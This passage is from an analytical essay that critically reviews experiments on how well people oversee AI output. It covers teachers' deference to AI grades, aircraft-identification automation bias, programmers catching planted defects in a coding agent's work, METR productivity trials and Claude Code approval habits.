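After grading, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions, and how well they understood its reasons. The researchers then estimated how much of the harsh-grade effect each perception explained. Perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares come from separate calculations and overlap, so they can't be added together. The researchers' interpretation is that teachers see a strict grader as competent and therefore leave its grade unchanged.

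This explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings. It requires teachers to have seen the AI as more able than a colleague, but on average they rated it as less able, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. If teachers leave a grade alone because they think the grader is able, the AI label should have made them correct more, as the same analysis suggests it did for lenient grades. In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou called the gap between what teachers said about AI and how they behaved the most surprising finding.

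Another problem is that teachers rated the grader after choosing their own grade, so someone who had just left a 5 in place may have rated the grader highly to be consistent. Goulas and colleagues chose this order so that the ratings could not influence the grades. They call the analysis suggestive for a different reason. Teachers gave their ratings after learning who had supposedly graded the work, so something unmeasured could have shaped both their ratings and their grades. The experiment shows that the AI label changed what teachers did with harsh grades, but the reason remains fairly uncertain.

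### Which teachers deferred most?

The finding most relevant to familiarity comes from dividing the teachers by how they had rated their own technological literacy before the grading task, on a scale from −5 to 5. The median rating was 4, so a split there compares teachers near the top of the scale with everyone else. The rating was also for technology in general, so it is a loose proxy for self-rated AI literacy.

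| Group with a significant effect (harsh grades) | Effect of the AI label | Group with no detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rated technological literacy | 0.486 | Low self-rated technological literacy |
| Under 51 | 0.463 | Older teachers |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 0.442 | Bachelor's degree only |
| Humanities | 0.533 | Science, technology and mathematics |

This table does not show that only technologically confident teachers defer to AI, because an effect can be significant in one group and non-significant in another without the groups differing. Splitting a sample leaves fewer people in each half, so an effect that is equally large in both can easily reach significance in only one. *p value variability and subgroup testing* gives an example in which a treatment helps men and women equally and the full trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing each sex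 separately lowers that chance to about 50% per test, so the chance that the treatment appears to work for exactly one sex is also about 50%.

Much the same is true of the teacher experiment. The standard error in the full harsh-grade sample is about 0.10, so in half of that sample it would be about 0.14. If the AI label had an effect of exactly 0.30 on every kind of teacher, each half would have a 56% chance of showing a significant result, and there would be a 49% chance that exactly one half did. Goulas and colleagues looked at nine or so characteristics, including gender, experience and school location, so several splits like those in the table would be unsurprising even if all teachers reacted identically.

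According to the reporting standard for randomised trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the question to ask about subgroups is whether their effects differ from each other. An interaction test answers it by comparing the difference between the two effects with its own standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}} .$$

By convention, the groups differ significantly if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* describes a made-up trial of a blood-pressure drug in which the test comparing patients under and over 50 gives a p-value of 0.89, which is no evidence that age matters. Such tests need far more people than a test of the overall effect, so they often miss real differences.

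Goulas and colleagues did run interaction tests. They warn that the intervals overlap for some comparisons, such as age, and that readers should treat differences between groups cautiously. A rough calculation for literacy supports the warning. If the two literacy groups were equally large, the effect in the low-literacy group must have been around 0.11 for the overall effect to come out at 0.30. The groups would then differ by about 0.37, with a standard error of at least 0.20, which gives a $z$ of 1.9 at most. So there may well be a real difference, but the evidence for it is borderline. (Overlap isn't a precise test either, since two 95% intervals can overlap slightly when the difference between the groups is significant.)

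The researchers drop this caution in their conclusion, writing that younger, more educated and more technologically confident experts are "especially prone" to accepting an AI's harsh grade. Monash Business School's account, *AI blind spot*, describes them as the least likely to challenge one.

That last description would not follow even if the groups really did differ. Each figure in the table is the gap with an AI's grade minus the gap with a colleague's. Suppose confident teachers ended up 1.1 points from the fair grade when correcting colleagues and 1.6 when correcting the AI, while less confident teachers ended up 1.6 points away in both cases. The AI label would have an effect of 0.5 points on the confident teachers and none on the others, but only because the confident teachers were better at correcting colleagues. Both groups would be equally good at correcting the AI. An employer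 choosing people to review AI grades needs to know each group's gap with the AI label, which someone could calculate from the public data.

The experiment's preregistration offers little support for the subgroup results. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the public entry, describes a plan for 600 teachers in two groups, one with a human first grader and one with an AI. It does not mention subgroups or a comparison of harsh and lenient grades. It also lists a different outcome, the distance between the teacher's grade and the first grader's. This change matters little for the harsh version, because a teacher who moves from 5 towards 8 gets as much further from 5 as they get closer to 8. The missing subgroup plan matters more, since researchers who look at many groups afterwards will usually find an apparent effect in at least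 one.

### Deference without a measure of confidence

Each teacher judged one item and did not say how sure they were, so the experiment measures deference (how far people let a recommendation stand), not calibration or discrimination. A teacher who left the 5 alone may have been certain it was right, or may have had serious doubts but not wanted to overrule the grader. Someone who is wrongly certain needs feedback on their accuracy, while someone with unspoken doubts might only need an easy way to pass the case to a second reviewer.

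The experiment also can't show how heavy use of AI affects oversight. Of the teachers, 48% said they used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, and 26% had never tried them. But the researchers asked about this only after the grading task, which could have affected the answers, and they report no comparison of users with non-users.

Two later trials by members of the same team address some of these questions. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025) describes a plan to have teachers grade several pieces of work, some with a correct AI suggestion, some with an incorrect one and some with none, and to compare teachers with different amounts of prior AI use. Including correct suggestions is an important improvement, because when every suggested grade is wrong, a teacher who distrusts all suggestions looks like an excellent overseer. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas,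 Megalokonomou and Tajali also ask teachers about their confidence.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

A much larger experiment looked directly at experience with AI and found that it had a nonlinear relationship with reliance on AI advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in 2022 in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. *International Studies Quarterly* published the final article in 2024.

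Participants decided whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only 7 or 10 seconds to look and with some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong. It came from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", and the adviser had either undergone extensive testing or was still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

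Horowitz and Kahn theorized that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little think they understand it and rely on it too much, and people who know a lot have learned its limits. This is a version of the "beginner's bubble", an idea from research on the Dunning–Kruger effect that a little learning makes people overconfident.

To test the theory, they combined three measures into an index from 0 to 1:

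- *Knowledge*, with a weight of one-fifth, was the score on two quiz questions about AI.
- *Familiarity*, with a weight of two-fifths, was whether people had heard or read about AI from friends, the news or elsewhere.
- *Experience*, also with a weight of two-fifths, combined programming experience with having used particular applications and recognising that they involved AI.

Part of this index tests participants' knowledge, whereas the teachers rated their own technological literacy. The knowledge test got the smallest weight because its two questions were so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both correctly. The index therefore mostly measures exposure to AI.

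The table shows how often the statistical model predicts that people would switch answers after advice from an AI.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All the measures show the expected rise and fall, but the curve is shallow. On the full index, people at the peak switched in 5 more rounds per 100 than people with no AI background. Skill at the task made at least as much difference. People who got every practice aeroplane wrong switched over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

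### Is a little knowledge riskier than none, or than a lot?

The right-hand end of the curve deserves some suspicion, because very few people had high scores. The average was about 0.23, three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and nobody scored above 0.90. The model describes the effect of the index score $x$ on the log-odds of switching as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{constant} + 1.289\,x - 1.547\,x^2 ,$$

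with the other variables held fixed. This curve peaks at $x = 1.289/(2 \times 1.547) = 0.42$. Starting from 20% at zero, it gives 25% at the peak and falls to 16% only at a score of 1, which no participant reached. At 0.90, the highest score anyone actually had, it gives about 19%. So the people with the most AI background seem to have deferred about as often as people with none, and not noticeably less.

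A squared term also forces the fitted curve to be symmetrical around its peak, even if most of the data lie on one side. According to the model, more than three-quarters of participants were on the rising side, where more AI background went with more switching. The unadjusted switching rates peak at a lower score, near the average, then decline and level off. The rise at low scores is therefore fairly solid, but it is much less certain where the fall begins and how large it is at high scores, where most professional overseers would be.

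The curve measures how much people rely on AI, but not whether they rely on it too much, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The average participant got 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, or 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who can barely tell the aeroplanes apart has good reason to follow an adviser who might know better.

An analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring the quality of people's decisions. It includes only switches from a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of these switches were improvements when AI background was low, and nearly 70% were when it was high. This fits the idea that people with more AI background are better at judging when to take advice. But it provides little evidence about people who were good at the task, and those are the people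 an organisation would want as overseers.

### The experiment repeated with military cadets

The closest follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the task, with the same aeroplanes, to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets scored much higher on the AI index, 0.41 against 0.25, and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly.

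In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for other differences. Switching to a wrong answer is always an error, unlike switching in general, so this comparison is better evidence about oversight than the original curve.

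Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets are further along the curve, where people know enough about AI to rely on it appropriately. Their regression gives this little support. When it controls for West Point attendance, a person's AI background has no detectable effect on following wrong advice (a coefficient of 0.069 with a standard error of 0.116). Something other than knowledge of AI may have set the cadets apart. They had military training, were much better at the task in practice (77% right against 52%), and took part as students of a course that gave bonus points for completing the survey. They also took part three years later than the comparison group, and all attended one American academy.

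The regression also doesn't disprove the curve. It assumes AI background has a straight-line effect, so a rise and a fall could cancel out. The study isn't an independent replication, because its comparison group comes from the 2022 data.

The cadets' attitudes may be more informative than their index scores. They were more excited about AI than the public and saw more uses for it, but they were less impressed by its accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were the larger group by 7 points. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the young people in the comparison group hardly reacted to testing. An employer would want overseers roughly like these cadets, who were enthusiastic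 about AI without overrating it and paid attention to how well it had been tested.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice as often as the public did, in about 44% of trials. This figure probably exaggerates people's aversion to AI. It is based on a number of trials equal to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If those rounds were counted, someone who was right, saw the AI agree and kept their answer would count as having rejected its advice.

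Other evidence does not settle whether the curve is real. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026) describes an experiment on AI advisers with a socially intelligent manner. People with higher AI literacy checked the advice more and suspended their own judgment less. Once the analysis accounted for such habits, literacy had no significant remaining link with harmful overreliance. This is consistent with literate people relying less on bad advice because they check more, but the study wasn't designed to show that. It also found no reliable sign that literacy protected people from the influence of the adviser's manner.

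*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram test that compared radiologists by domain expertise rather than familiarity with AI. When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists rated 24.8% of mammograms correctly, slightly more than inexperienced ones but far fewer than very experienced ones. If a middle level of knowledge is dangerous, that may be true only of knowledge about AI.

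### Do the teachers and the aeroplane experiment agree?

The two results seem to conflict. The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who rated their technological literacy highest, whereas Horowitz and Kahn found the most reliance among people with a middling AI background. But the experiments measured different things, and nobody tested the teachers' knowledge of AI, so we can't tell where they would fall on Horowitz and Kahn's index. Teachers who rate their technological literacy at 5 out of 5 might know little about AI and belong in the middle of the index. That would put them in the beginner's bubble, and both results would fit the theory. However, if the least confident teachers had deferred most, one could just as easily have placed them in the middle of the index.

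Education allows a more direct comparison, since both studies recorded it in much the same way. In the aeroplane experiment, each additional level of education was associated with 0.7 percentage points more switching after AI advice and 0.5 points more after human advice, so educated people were a little more willing to take advice from either source. The teacher experiment subtracts deference to colleagues from deference to AI. By that measure, education would have made almost no difference in the aeroplane experiment, whereas it seemed to matter a good deal among teachers. Age made almost no difference to switching in the aeroplane experiment either. That experiment had the bigger sample, and it gives little support to the larger effects found among younger and postgraduate teachers. This is another reason to wait for a replication before choosing reviewers by age, degree or confidence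 with technology.

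## Programmers reviewing a coding agent's hidden mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers reviewed several pieces of work by an AI coding agent, some of which were correct. Unlike the teachers in the grading experiment, they said how confident they were in each review. The researchers also recorded how much the programmers had used AI agents and how skilled they were in Python, the language of the tasks, so the study compares domain expertise with heavy AI use in the same people.

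Each programmer did six short tasks. In each, they asked the agent to write one Python function, and the agent put the code directly into their file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, ask the agent questions, and run automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The code had to pass these checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

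The researchers decided in advance what the agent would produce:

- In two tasks, its code was correct.
- In two tasks, its code had a *silent defect*, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks.
- In two tasks, its code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Each programmer did one task of each of the three kinds, saw how their solutions had turned out, and then did another of each kind. The silent defects were planted errors, so the share that programmers fixed, 28 of 71 (39%), is an error-catch rate.

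### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described prompting and approving without thinking about the content. They therefore measured three kinds of oversight separately. *Perceived oversight* is how well people think they have checked. After each task, the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had evaluated the agent's suggestions and how confident they were that the final solution met every requirement. *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do to check, such as reading code, rereading the requirements, running tests and questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* is whether the programmers fixed the defect.

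Organisations can easily record the first two by asking reviewers to sign off their work or logging their test runs. Measuring the third requires knowing where the errors are, so the researchers planted them.

### How reviewers missed a billing error

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well. If a member paid $40 and was fully refunded, the code gave a balance of $40 instead of $0.

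A programmer could rerun the example in the task description, or ask the agent to "check" its code, and still miss this error. Even a test more specific to billing, such as one with a cancelled charge, would pass, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To find the error, a programmer had to test a charge together with a refund, or notice the problem while reading the code. They then had to realise that $40 was the wrong answer and repair the refund logic.

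Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far programmers got in every silent-defect task. The table covers the 43 defects that they failed to fix.

| How far the programmer got | Defects not fixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested something specific to the task, but not what was wrong | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
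| Recognised the defect but did not fix it properly | 4 |

Few programmers skipped checking altogether, but in two-thirds of the failures they never tested a requirement specific to the task. Programmers who produced evidence of the defect usually fixed it (26 of 35). Telling reviewers to check more would probably not help much unless they also learned what to check.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes some of them treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct, a habit that would let silent defects through.

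The billing error was the easiest to catch, and 9 of 12 programmers fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the defect in a function that merged overlapping classes in a timetable. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose, so the overall 39% is weak evidence of how many of an agent's mistakes programmers would catch at work.

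### Python skill and experience with agents

Programmers who rated their Python skill higher fixed more silent defects.

| Self-rated Python skill | Programmers | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The correlation between skill and fixing defects was 0.34 (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with fixing defects (p > 0.48). The paper gives no coefficient for agent experience, but with 36 people, a p-value that high means the correlation was between about −0.12 and 0.12.

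The results seem to suggest that domain expertise helps people catch an agent's errors and heavy use of agents does not, but the evidence that expertise helps is weak. The six beginners fixed 2 of 12 defects, and one more fix would have raised their rate from 17% to 25%. The correlation of 0.34 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.60, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. Participants also rated their own skill, although the levels referred to concrete abilities, such as reading and writing simple scripts.

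The null result for agent experience is even less certain. A study of 36 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.45 or larger. If agent experience mattered as much as Python skill appeared to, the study would have only about a 53% chance of finding a significant effect. Frequent use of agents could therefore still make people moderately better or worse at catching errors.

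The study also does not establish that Python skill matters more than agent experience. That would take a direct comparison, as with the subgroups of teachers. If Python skill and agent experience are unrelated, comparing their correlations gives a $z$ between about 0.9 and 1.9, and even the top of that range is just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their *d*′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was about 0.6, where 0 would be pure guessing. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that Python expertise,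 programming experience or use of language models predicted accuracy.

The two experiments had similar results for experience with AI but conflicting results for Python skill. One possible reason for the conflict is that Kaufman and Murali had people judge short pieces of code in an online survey, while the programmers working with the agent had tools for running tests. Skilled programmers may be better mainly at thinking of tests that reveal mistakes. Most people in the survey also reported at least moderate Python proficiency, so there were few beginners to compare them with.

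Smaller studies suggest something similar about AI use. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues gave 20 students programming tasks to solve with AI tools. Students with more programming experience solved more tasks correctly, but those who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot more often did not do significantly better. All the students used Copilot at least weekly, so the study could not compare users with non-users. It also measured how well students did the tasks, not how well they caught errors.

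In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional engineers work with an AI assistant on code with security risks that the instructions did not mention. Only two engineers noticed any of these risks unprompted. One had started work before language models became widely available, and the other while they were spreading. Two successes are too few to show whether any background factor reliably predicts success. One of the two had asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, which is more specific than asking it to check the code.

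Domain expertise may help partly because experienced people read more carefully. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. Developers with more years of experience reported reading more carefully (a correlation of 0.27), and those who read more carefully reported accepting fewer bugs (−0.53). But developers can only report the bugs they later discovered, so those who rarely look back at their code may seem to accept fewer bugs than they do.

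None of these studies found that people who use AI more are better at catching its errors. An employer choosing code reviewers therefore has some reason to look for programming skill, but no good reason yet to accept frequent use of agents instead.

### Confidence in code with a defect

Programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 silent-defect tasks they failed. Their average confidence was about 4.05 when they failed to fix the defect and 4.25 when they succeeded, so confidence was a poor indicator of mistakes. Less experienced programmers fixed fewer defects but were not correspondingly less confident.

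Beginners may be confident because they trust the agent more than themselves. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that researchers with less programming experience had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while more experienced researchers had more confidence in themselves. At four years of experience, confidence in the AI and in themselves was about equal. A high confidence rating may reflect people's opinion of the tool more than of their own checking, as with the people who overrated ChatGPT on law school questions.

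The ratings are clearer evidence of poor discrimination than of overconfidence. The programmers could have been highly confident in their failures without being overconfident overall, because they did not know which of the six tasks contained a silent defect, and most did not. Suppose everyone handed in correct code in the other tasks, as is plausible when the agent's code was already right or the checks had forced a repair. About 80% of all final solutions would then have been correct, and a rating of 4 out of 5 every time might have been reasonable. A programmer who gave those ratings would, like Anna in the earlier example, be well calibrated on average but unable to tell which verdicts to doubt.

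Kaufman and Murali also found poor discrimination, with average confidence staying between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not people judged it correctly. When a comment described an assertion incompletely, people were more confident than when there was no comment (an average of 4.25, compared with 3.99) but no more accurate, and they were less accurate than people who saw a complete description. An overseer may feel surer simply because the AI has given an explanation.

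Feedback after the first three tasks barely changed the programmers' confidence. On silent-defect tasks, average confidence went from 4.17 to 4.09, while the share of defects fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Dissanayake and colleagues report no evidence that calibration improved, but if success rises while confidence stays level, the gap between confidence and success must shrink.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in about 91% of silent-defect tasks in both rounds, but they recognised the defect more often in the second round, in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the feedback, because no group worked without it and everyone had also had more practice. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Such suspicion may be useful, but it might not last in a job where people have no reason to expect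 traps.

### Thoroughness and time as warning signs

Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the silent defect. The ratings averaged 4.14 when programmers fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Sixteen programmers fixed only one of their two silent defects, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on that one (p = 0.014).

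A likely reason is that people can remember how they checked but have no direct way of knowing that they missed an error. Lau and colleagues' questionnaire about checking habits may predict fact-checking accuracy for the same reason.

The thoroughness ratings were useful only for comparing a person's reviews with each other. When people rated themselves more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run more tests. But people who gave high ratings throughout did not spend significantly longer or run significantly more tests than people who gave low ones. An employer could therefore use a drop below someone's usual rating as a reason for a second review, but should not rank reviewers by their ratings. The ratings also cover only the kind of checking people were asked to rate, and developers who check code carefully may check other things less closely. *From Delegation to Action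 Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of surveyed developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code still often approved some of an agent's actions without close review.

Programmers also spent longer on tasks where they caught the silent defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this difference must be the time they spent repairing the code. The thoroughness ratings have a similar weakness, because people gave them at the end of the task, and someone who has just found and fixed a bug has good reason to say they checked thoroughly. Neither result proves that more effort would have caught more defects.

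Kaufman and Murali's experiment is a better test because nobody had to repair anything. People still took longer when they correctly rejected a faulty assertion (123 seconds) than when they wrongly accepted one (97 seconds). Some may have spent the extra time confirming a suspicion they already had.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, added deliberately wrong suggestions to a code-completion tool used by 55 students. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted slightly fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.26). The share of all suggestions that students accepted with a single keypress was a much stronger predictor of accepting wrong ones (0.73). That link is partly true by definition, because anyone who accepts nearly every suggestion will accept the wrong ones too.

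Simple counts of activity can mislead an employer. In the agent experiment, programmers were not typing 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they did not. They may have been reading or thinking. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart and breathing measures, but found none that reliably predicted whether someone would catch a defect.

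### After a visible failure

Programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 cases (9.1%) when they did one task with correct code in between. The difference was significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but the effect fades after a single success. This fits what some people said in the interviews. One recalled that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". It also fits older research on automation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that people are more likely to monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable, and that this happens to both experts and novices.

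The evidence is thin, however, because the 9.1% comes from only six people. It is also too low for the explanation. Programmers who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed 38.9% of such defects. If a failure only made people alert for a while, their catch rate should have returned to about that level, not dropped to a quarter of it. Nor is the 50% significantly higher than 38.9%. The result may owe more to the six people who did badly than to a burst of alertness in the others. (The counts may be off by one. The overall rate after a visible failure implies 14 defects fixed, not 13, and one of the reported p-values fits 13 of 24, but this would not change the conclusion.)

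Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive and recommend larger studies that vary the timing of warnings. If the effect is real and this short-lived, one reminder at the start of a shift would do little to help a reviewer who then sees a long run of correct work.

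## Experienced developers' estimates and approval habits

Developers who use AI at work see long runs of correct output, and nobody plants errors for them to find, so data from real work rarely show how many mistakes they catch. But some studies measure how well developers judge AI's effect on their work, and others measure how closely they watch an agent once they are used to it.

METR, the organisation that questioned Anthropic's staff survey, ran a randomised trial of the first kind between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without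 AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed the time they needed.

| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
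| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed about 119. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even at the lower end, their later estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

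The developers misjudged how long their work would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe for a single task. They kept track of the time they actually spent fairly well. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the hours developers logged.

Like Ben in the earlier example, the developers were badly calibrated but still had a fair idea of which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast time savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank.

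### Did experience with AI help?

Most of the developers had used language models for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. Developers who had used it were slowed down about as much as the others, and the slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use.

The only developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, which might suggest that practice eventually helps. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial, and AI had slowed him down. When both are counted, this group's speed-up falls from roughly 25% to about zero. Becker and colleagues add that heavy users may become less skilled at working without AI, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

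The paper does not compare how accurately developers with different levels of experience estimated their own speed. With seven Cursor users and nine non-users, such a comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The trial therefore can't show whether experienced AI users misjudge their speed more or less than others.

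Among the outside forecasters, the 54 machine learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, were as wrong as the 34 economists, although both groups had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accuracy. The developers, who knew the projects, were less wrong. This fits the idea that knowing the subject helps more than knowing AI, but the comparison is loose because the developers forecast their own individual tasks while the experts forecast the overall result.

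### The follow-up with newer tools

METR did not find the slowdown again in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

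METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

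The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to complete without AI.

METR reported no comparison between developers' estimates of their own speed and their measured times in the second trial, so it is unknown whether the estimates were still biased. METR based its warning about self-reports on the first trial. If the returning developers still believed that AI saved them 20%, they would have been almost exactly right without having become better at judging. A person's overestimate with one generation of tools therefore does not reliably predict how far off they will be with the next.

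In a separate survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains in value. They may have been more biased, but they may also have gained more, since people who gain a lot from AI have good reason to use it a lot. METR had no measurements to compare the answers with.

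METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that the staff remembered the 2025 result and lowered their estimates, though their work may also differ from other people's. If the first explanation is right, learning how wrong similar people have been tempers estimates more than long use of the tools does.

### What misjudging speed says about oversight

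The developers who misjudged their speed in 2025 seem to have checked the AI's work fairly carefully. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code they used, and more than half said they usually made major changes to it. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Other developers reviewed their finished work, and the time spent correcting it afterward did not differ significantly between tasks done with and without AI.

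None of these findings measures how often developers catch errors. Careful checking takes time, so a slowdown can partly reflect good oversight. A developer who accepted everything unread might have finished sooner and estimated the time savings more accurately.

Estimating time saved also requires different information from judging whether code is correct. Developers in the trial had to compare weeks of work with an alternative they never saw, whereas a reviewer can read the code and run it. Someone can estimate time savings poorly and still review code well, so the trial is only indirect evidence about oversight.

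The study's most relevant finding for overseers may be that the developers' beliefs barely changed. After many hours of work with the tools, their average estimate of the time saved had fallen only from 24% to 20%. They had no running comparison to correct their estimates, and overseers who never find out which errors they missed are in a similar position.

### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

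Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reflect oversight more directly because they record when people let an agent act and when they stop it. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code by default asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

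Experienced users may have stopped looking because, after hundreds of uneventful sessions, they expect nothing to go wrong. Or they may have changed how they supervise. Someone who approves each step can refuse it beforehand and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes off course. Anthropic favours the second explanation and describes a gradual build-up of trust. It also notes that some of the change may come from people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

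The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users are still watching. More automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise, so experienced users probably interrupt more often even under the same settings. If all sessions were equally long, the extra automatic sessions could explain the whole rise only if people interrupted about 21% of steps in automatic sessions and 1% in the others. If automatic sessions were three times as long as the others, they couldn't explain the whole rise, whatever the interruption rates.

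But users may interrupt for reasons other than catching an error, such as changing their minds or remembering something they forgot to mention. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, where it makes more mistakes, so they could interrupt more often and still miss a larger share of them. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

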